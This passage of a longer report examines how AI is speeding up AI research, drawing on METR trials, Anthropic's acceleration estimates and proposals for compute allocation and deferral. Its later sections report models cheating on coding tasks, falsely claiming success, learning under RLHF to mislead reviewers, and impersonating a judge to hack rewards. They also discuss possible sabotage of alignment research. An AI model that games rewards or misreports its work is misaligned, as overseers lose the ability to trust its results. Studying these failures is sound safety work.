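Institutions that AI does not speed up get only the calendar time, $P/c + D$. When $c$ rises from 1 to 2, their four years become two, and a two-year deferral only restores the original four. The EU's AI Act took more than four years from proposal to its first duties for general-purpose models, so it would have come too late in every row of the table. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the same concern, that automated research could speed up AI progress without speeding up the human and institutional processes that have to respond to it. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), adds that restraint is an especially political problem, and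 that AI labour may help less with it than with alignment research.

### When the work does not reduce the danger

The formula counts work, on the assumption that work makes people safer. The economist Gan (2026) drops that assumption in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In Gan's model, an AI company initially devotes 50% of its growing computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge $S$, which multiplies the monthly hazard of catastrophe by $e^{-S}$.

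Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The numbers are judgements, so the results depend on those judgements being right. In the example, 18 months pass between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the chance of losing control in that time is 75%. A one-year pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety research, cuts this to 15%.

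The result changes if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power, which stretches the 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, this slowdown raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because each dangerous model stays in use for longer. In the simple formula, a delay with $s = 0$ has no benefit but does no harm.

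Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, but the size of this effect limits what a regulator can guarantee. Gan shows that no rule can guarantee both a hazard below about 5% a month and a delay of no more than a year in development unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the paper's example implies.

The model can also be used to check Carlsmith's suggestion about timing. Gan finds that a one-year pause works best right at the start, even if safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for later models. The best start then moves to about the ninth month, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 27% instead of 30%, a small gain for nine more months of exposure to increasingly dangerous systems. But Gan's model begins when AI can already automate software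 engineering, so the result does not favour pausing before AI tools are useful.

### Why the two speedups move together

Safety and capability researchers do many of the same tasks, such as writing code, preparing data, training models, running experiments and reading one another's papers. A tool that halves the time needed to set up a training run halves it for both groups. The two groups also compete for the same chips.

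Safety and capabilities research also overlap in their results. Tuning models on human ratings began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. One reader of Carlsmith's essay expected the same problem with research into how AI systems work internally. The reader doubted that researchers, even if they came to understand an artificial mind, could use that knowledge to make AI safer without also making it more capable.

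The AI Futures Project thinks most research will probably combine safety and capabilities work. It modelled a rule that reserves 25% of a company's computing power for safety research and leaves only 5% for capability research. It assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power spent on them directly, which effectively doubled the computing power for capability research.

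Safety and capabilities research share tools and results, which keeps $s/c$, the ratio of their speedups, from moving very far from 1. The most likely reason for the ratio to fall below 1 is that safety is harder to measure, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that this may make it harder to speed up. There is little data on either speedup, and most of it is about coding.

### What could separate them

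The most direct way to change the ratio of safety to capability research is to change where the computing power goes. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research. Since inspectors could not easily tell safety research from capability research, companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety share to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant.

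Gan's assumptions give a rough idea of what such a rule could achieve. In Gan's model, half of safety learning needs no computing power of its own, and the other half grows with the square root of the computing power it gets. Raising safety's share of the company's computing power from 5% to 25% therefore makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. Cutting capability research's share from 50% to 7.7% slows that research by a factor of about 2.5. Together these changes would raise $s/c$ about fourfold, mostly by slowing capabilities. Even if safety research got all of the company's computing power, it would go only 2.7 times as fast as it does with 5%.

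The source of the computing power also matters. Taking it from customers raises $s$ without changing $c$, while taking it from capability research raises $s$ and lowers $c$. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), compares how much customers lose in each case, including from the later arrival of better models. They lose less if the computing power comes from capability research once that research uses more than 64% of the total. According to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers.

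Access rules could also let AI speed up safety research more than capabilities research. The AI Futures Project suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it was trained. Exempting safety researchers would give them better AI than capabilities researchers have, but the group would drop the exemption if companies abused it. Auditors would again have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, this time by looking at what the models were doing.

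Deferring agency is a rule about access, and it could raise or lower the ratio. Losing coding agents would slow AI research a good deal. People who forecast, criticise arguments or analyse policy would lose less, because a system that only answers questions suits their work. But alignment researchers who run experiments on models would lose about as much as anyone. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks less agentic systems could offer many of the benefits of dangerous ones, though he expects harsher trade-offs than plans like Aguirre's allow for.

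Some work improves safety without speeding up the training of the next model, such as developing a vaccine, a cheap test for a new virus or a way to verify compliance with a treaty. Carlsmith includes such work because it would leave a hostile AI with fewer ways to do harm. AI help in these fields raises $s$ with little effect on $c$, but it protects people only against particular attacks and does not advance alignment.

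### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He called this differential technological development, and his examples included developing vaccines and sensors ahead of biological weapons. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but that people could influence how fast each technology arrived and in what order.

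Bostrom called an advance that helps attack and defence equally "neutral" from a security perspective. In the formula, this is the case where $s = c$ and $D = 0$, and the amount of safety work stays the same. But institutions that still move at their old speed are worse off, because they have less time. Bostrom also put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and having it early would reduce other risks. Supporters of deferral accept his method but put superintelligent agents among the technologies to slow down.

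Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more power, such as air filtering, open-source vaccines and secure software. For AI, he recommends building tools today rather than highly autonomous agents, and later linking people and AI more closely through brain-computer interfaces.

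In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin answers what he considered the most compelling criticism of his first essay. The critics said that speeding up good technologies would be enough if strong AI were fifty years away, but that with only a few years left, people also had to slow the bad ones. In the formula's terms, he had proposed raising $s$, and they replied that he also needed a longer $D$. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since made a similar shift. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says he has become convinced that investing in risk prevention is not enough, and that companies must slow capabilities so that prevention can keep up.

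Buterin would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That would be an enormous $s$, but it would come from human urgency, because a cut that deep would also remove most of the AI help. In his most detailed design, industrial AI chips would run only with weekly approval from three international bodies, and each approval would cover every chip or none, so governments could not keep some chips running for alignment research while they stopped the rest.

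## Measured speedups in AI research

AI companies do much of their research by writing code and running experiments, so most attempts to measure how much AI speeds up that research have started with programmers. The most careful early attempt found that AI slowed programmers down.

### Two trials with programmers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on in a project they already knew well, for a total of 246 tasks that took two hours each on average. METR then randomly chose, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude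 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing they still thought it had saved 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted savings of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

Other researchers had found large gains. In two laboratory experiments, AI made programmers 56% and 21% faster, and field studies found 14% to 51% more output. Becker and colleagues think both kinds of study can mislead. Laboratory tasks tend to be small and self-contained, such as writing a basic web server, and the model's training data probably included many similar ones. In field studies, measured output rises when AI writes longer code that does the same job, or when people split one change into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this second problem by defining each task before randomly assigning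 whether AI could be used on it.

Their setting was hard for AI, though. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for changes. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five and stress that many of the causes were specific to this setting. An AI researcher writing a fresh script for a new experiment was probably getting more help even then. The more lasting result is that the developers were wrong about whether AI had helped them at all, which is a reason to distrust later self-reported figures.

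METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. In the table, the speedup factor is the time without AI divided by the time with it.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
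| 10 of the original 16, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result on its own proves a speedup. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, calls the estimate for the returning developers "essentially unchanged". That is hard to reconcile with a change from 19% more time to 18% less, even though the two intervals overlap slightly.

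METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than measured, because the trial missed the people and tasks that gain most from AI. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing number of developers refused to take part. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant never finished any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

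A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, which cuts the total from 20 hours to 13.8, a saving of 31%. If the developer leaves those three out of the trial because they would be miserable to do without AI, the measured saving is 10%.

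METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more of the developers who least wanted to work without AI. Some developers now ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so they could not say how long a task had taken them. METR thinks the missing people and tasks were a minority, which limits the bias, but it calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the speedup. The same design will work less well as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

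### From faster coding to faster research

Later estimates therefore rely mostly on surveys, counts of code and benchmark scores. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI around March 2026, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. This gap makes sense if people spend some of the saved time on tasks they would once have considered not worth the effort. METR doubts that the gains are this large, because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's survey of its own staff was little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

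Counts of code give much bigger numbers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. It does not follow that they did eight times as much research, and a short calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, while reading, discussion and the interpretation of results take as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the researcher's work as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

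$$\frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/10} \approx 1.56$$

Experiments also need computing power, and faster coding does not supply any. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats researchers' labour and computing power as about equally important, so that the discovery of better training methods speeds up only with the square root of labour. The square root of 1.56 is 1.25. Better methods are in turn only one source of progress, since companies also train each generation of models with more computing power. If each source supplies half of the progress, the overall pace is

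$$\frac{1 + 1.25}{2} = 1.125$$

times the old one. Coding ten times as fast has made AI progress one eighth faster.

This probably underestimates how much the researcher gains, because it assumes people keep doing the same mix of work. Once code takes little effort to write, they can write more of it to save effort elsewhere, such as by automating an analysis they used to do by hand. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's eightfold increase. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

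There is some evidence against that assumption, at least outside AI companies. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the software company Faros collected on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output. People spend some of the time they save on writing code checking and repairing it.

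### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The broadest measurement comes from one company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff (about two and a half full-time equivalents) studied how much AI was speeding up research there. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training runs, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the analysis.

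METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Most of the public evidence for a speedup comes from a single index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic keeps its own version, and scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

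The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The lower figure is arguably the better guide to AI as a whole. But the danger that deferral is meant to postpone would arrive as soon as one company's AI became capable enough, so a doubling at one leading company still matters a lot.

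METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other factors had played a part in late 2025. The index's pace is now 1.9 times what it was, and attributing 80% of that increase to AI gives a speedup from AI of about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), at the AI Futures Project, reached the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

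Readers cannot check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to separate AI's contribution from everything else. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

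In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise at its usual pace. He thinks the data on unreleased models rules that out. He also notes that Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 or more in a system card about six weeks earlier.

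In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speedup of its research as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

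The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define dramatically accelerated progress. In its filing to go public, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" that definition, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR therefore differ little on the number. The larger doubt is how well an index of benchmark scores, many of them near their maximum, tracks the difficulty of real research.

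### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra, who also works at METR but had no part in the assessment, runs the bottleneck calculation in reverse. If AI has doubled overall progress while training compute grew as before, better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast. The calculation assumes that the pace of these improvements rises with the square root of researchers' labour, so labour must have sped up four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so each new one takes more work. She compares a tenfold gain to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else.

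Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The 2025 trial makes that agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Such a large gain is also in tension with another METR finding, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Labour can go ten times as fast only if the tasks AI does not speed up previously took no more than a tenth of researchers' working time. That is possible if AI helps with nearly everything under human direction, but it is a demanding condition. It would not have to hold if AI contributed less or if computing power were less of a bottleneck.

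### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, considers whether the capabilities feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating even with fixed computing power. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he breaks the loop into three stages: a more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a still more capable model.

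METR's report changed his view most about the supply of labour. Useful labour seems to have grown very quickly while the index rose by only about two years' worth of earlier progress, so each gain in capability produced more labour than he had expected.

Davidson learned less about whether that labour adds to research effort, because experiments also need computing power. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth accelerates too. But he finds it more plausible that scarce computing power will cap the speedup at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. He also raises the possibility that some of the best methods work, or show their value, only in very large training runs. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next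 year (also reported in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Some of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from causes other than AI. Davidson takes this as a small sign that it has become easier to turn research effort into better models. He argues that people who doubt AI's contribution should reach the same conclusion, because if AI did not cause the faster progress, and neither hiring nor experiment compute jumped, each unit of effort must be producing more than before. He therefore thinks accelerating progress has become more likely, but that it "could still go either way".

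AI could also loosen the limit on computing power if it became better than people at choosing experiments. Suppose a model chose them so well that a laboratory got the same results with half the computing power. That would have much the same effect as doubling the number of chips for experiments, which in Cotra's model would speed up the discovery of methods by about 40%, on top of any gain in labour.

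If the loop does strengthen itself, the speedup of capability work will keep rising while people debate deferral. A delay that starts a year later would then start from much more capable models. This is a reason to act early that is missed by assuming a fixed speedup factor.

### Tasks that need judgment

Most of these measurements involve work whose results can be checked. Epoch AI, the research group behind the public capabilities index, found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers automatically. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much where correctness is harder to verify.

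METR added harder and more open-ended work to its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

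Models did much worse on two tasks that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do see improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so these results may not hold for later models. They still suggest that skill at coding and optimisation may not extend to deciding which outcomes are worth measuring.

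OpenAI's records of its own work show similar unevenness. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents completed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). The 46% success rate puts the agents' time horizon on OpenAI's research at a few hours, around a tenth of the figure on METR's tasks, though the tasks and the models differ.

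The gap is wider if the work has to be reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Extrapolations from METR's chart give lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Critics have replied that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both. Naam's comparison is good evidence that a model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do any 27-hour job. It provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's progress has doubled, because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

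### What a ban on agents would give up

The largest speedups come from people who use agents. Kwa's estimate covers only coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers running coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people set priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than its counts of code and experiments, but says agents are meaningfully accelerating research. The trials showed a slowdown in early 2025 and signs of a speedup in the months when agents such as Claude Code were spreading.

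Tool AI may help more than these studies measured, because the models also became much better over the same period. None of the studies had researchers use the models of late 2026 only to answer questions. A model used that way could still suggest experiments and interpret the results, with people carrying them out. Such a team would run experiments more slowly but might still waste fewer of them. A strict tool period would therefore probably forgo most of the measured help but keep a part whose size these studies did not measure.

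A rule against AI agents would slow capability research as well as safety research. Suppose AI currently doubles the speed of both, the rule would lower both speedups to 1.2, and dangerous AI is four years of unassisted capability research away. That research would take about 3.3 calendar years under the rule instead of two. Safety researchers would still complete four years' worth of work in that time, and legislatures and inspectors would have an extra 16 months. However, if a deferral added further years, each would contain 1.2 years' worth of safety work instead of two.

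A looser deferral that allows coding assistants to work in a loop would keep most of the speedup, and therefore most of the problem that the delay is meant to address. Anthropic's pace of progress appears to have doubled while people were still directing the research and AI could not yet do its most important parts alone. A ban on more autonomous agents would not prevent this kind of acceleration unless it also limited computing power or the use of AI for capability research.

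### The missing measurement for safety research

None of these studies measures how much AI speeds up safety research. The trials timed general software work, and the assessment of Anthropic covers capability on well-specified tasks. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capability and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Even a completed check would have shown only how the computing power was divided, not how much faster either kind of work goes with AI.

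METR's request for new evaluations comes closest to direct evidence, since designing tests for dangerous abilities is a common kind of safety work. The models produced nothing that METR's staff could use. Scoring philosophical arguments is also similar to assessing a theoretical proposal for alignment. Two tasks are a small sample, but both fit the expectation that AI speeds up safety research less than capability research when results can't be scored automatically.

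Cotra's calculation gives some reason to expect the opposite in other parts of the field. In her model, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles the rate at which training methods are discovered, because computing power limits experiments. Research that needed almost no computing power could go four times as fast with the same gain, and Gan's model assumes that half of safety learning is of this kind. But the gain in labour may not carry over to safety research, because AI that helps an engineer set up experiments four times as fast may help much less in working out whether a model is deceiving its users.

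AI could therefore have sped up safety research by more or less than capabilities research. If AI has made capability progress 1.7 times as fast but has not sped up safety research, safety researchers will complete 59% as much work before dangerous systems arrive as they would have without AI. If AI has also made safety research three times as fast, they will complete 76% more work than they would have without AI.

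## Whether AI-assisted alignment research can be trusted

Faster safety research helps only if people can tell which results are right. The third premise is that the tools' work is correct often enough to rely on. If it isn't, a tool period could end with a large body of convincing research but no safe way to build agents.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the reviewers. Suppose 10% of the alignment proposals that AI produces are right, and reviewers accept 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 proposals they accept nine right ones and 27 wrong ones, so only a quarter of the accepted proposals are right. In general, if a share $p$ of proposals is right, and reviewers accept right ones at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$, the share of accepted proposals that is right is

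$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

| Case | Wrong proposals that reviewers accept | Accepted and right, per 100 | Accepted and wrong, per 100 | Share of accepted proposals that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 30% | 9 | 27 | 25% |
| More persuasive AI | 60% | 9 | 54 | 14% |
| Better checking | 5% | 9 | 4.5 | 67% |

The AI in the second case is as good at research as it was at the start, but better at making wrong proposals look right. Because wrong proposals outnumber right ones nine to one, rejecting wrong ones matters far more than accepting the last few right ones. If reviewers at the starting point accepted every right proposal, the share of accepted proposals that are right would rise only from 25% to 27%.

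### How wrong research gets accepted

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen without any AI intending harm. Developers train models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers. This training makes the types of error that people can spot rarer, but it leaves the other types in place and encourages those that make answers more appealing. The remaining errors are therefore mostly the ones that reviewers are worst at seeing.

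Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are most worried about tasks where success has no clear criteria and human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test of today's model implies about a much more capable successor. Alignment researchers can't safely give the successor the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

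Researchers in other sciences also make errors of judgment, but they can usually correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may discover their errors too late, because a company could rely on a mistaken safety assessment and release a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

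AI can also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that saves a test for hidden goals as "scheming_test.py", a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model also tend to overlook the same problems. Suppose three studies each support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 67% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one is right. If all three rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance is still 67%, and a reviewer who counts them as separate evidence will be badly overconfident.

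Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch many of these errors fairly easily today, but that will get harder as models take on work that is harder to check and reviewers have to read more of it in less time.

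Deliberate sabotage is a separate problem, because reviewers would have to find flaws that a capable AI had hidden from them. A tool without goals of its own should have no motive to sabotage research. But developers can train a tool on human approval as easily as they can train an agent on it, and the tool will then learn to make the same persuasive errors. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to avoid these errors too, but most tool AI in use today has had some training on approval.

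### The plan to have AI do the research

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 that researchers aim for a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and aimed to solve the alignment problem within four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he helped run one of the trials described below.

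Carlsmith defends a version of the plan in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He argues that building an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and is probably much easier. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the AI researcher first and then use its help to build the superintelligence.

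In Carlsmith's view, whether researchers can trust AI help with alignment depends on the type of research. Work that aims to improve a measurement, such as how often a model flatters its users, is the easiest to check. Experimental work like that in biology or physics is harder to check because people have to interpret the results, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment. He puts much of alignment research in this category and is fairly optimistic about automating it. He is most worried about conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or judging a whole safety plan, because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. Philosophers and futurists work this way too, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

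Reviewers can also consider where a piece of research came from. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and few people could invent such a story. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the detail would prove nothing. Similarly, people trust a colleague's work partly because they know the colleague is trying to get it right, and they have much less evidence that an AI is trying to do so.

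Carlsmith hopes to use the research that people can check to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, automated researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI help let people find mistakes they had missed. He is unsure how far such methods would go. A large team of untrained people probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, even if they watched AI systems debate it.

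Wentworth, who criticised Carlsmith's account of the sweet spot, thinks plausible but wrong research is more likely to cause catastrophe than a scheming AI. He expects companies to ask early AI for a solution to alignment, get an answer that looks good to people who don't understand the problem, and build a superintelligence that relies on it. If he is right, the main advantage of tools, which is that they have no motive for sabotage, protects against the less likely danger.

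Some researchers conclude that people must make the conceptual progress before they hand the work to AI, because someone who doesn't know what a solution would have to look like can't recognise one, whoever wrote it. But human experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so work done entirely by people would still need reviewers who can tell good from bad. It would also take much longer without the speedup from AI tools.

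Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies also need better ways to check AI's work in other fields and will pay to develop them. But he thinks they might automate capability research first and reach the harder sciences too late. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* added that capability research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, no matter how hard people work on automating the latter, partly because capability researchers can always recover from a failure and try again.

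### What training on approval does to answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. RLHF is the standard method of training a model on human ratings. The researchers trained two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write short programs, using rewards designed to imitate human approval. Both models were tools, since they only produced text for people to judge. Thirty-five paid readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a story was correct. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

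Reviewers approved more of the output after training, but its accuracy barely improved. Their approval of wrong answers about stories rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. If reviewers of alignment research changed as much as the program reviewers did, the share of approved proposals that are right in the example above would fall from 25% to 17%.

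The trained models had learned to invent more convincing quotations and statistics. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a reviewer was likely to try. Reviewers spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless. A technique that had almost perfectly detected flaws planted in another model did no better than chance on these models.

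Those figures now look unreliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The scoring program was not given the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the model did not learn to exploit the scoring.

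They retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human reviewers. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but object that the experiment provides little evidence of how strongly ordinary training acts on that incentive.

When Chandna and colleagues withheld the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and the model still did not exploit the scoring. Missing information was therefore not enough to produce the effect, which weakens the case for treating the flawed version as a fair picture of conceptual alignment research, where neither the AI nor the reviewer can look up the answer.

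Other studies support the general mechanism. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models that were rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The problem has also appeared in a released product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

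The clearest measurements come from mathematics, where researchers can withhold the correct answers during training and use them afterwards to check the results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve competition problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Eventually, accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training these appeared in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's own reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

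A person would not fall for that trick, so the experiment can't show how badly human reviewers would do. It does show a model learning to win approval for wrong answers, even though nobody designed the reward to encourage this and the model could only write text.

### Trials of AI researchers

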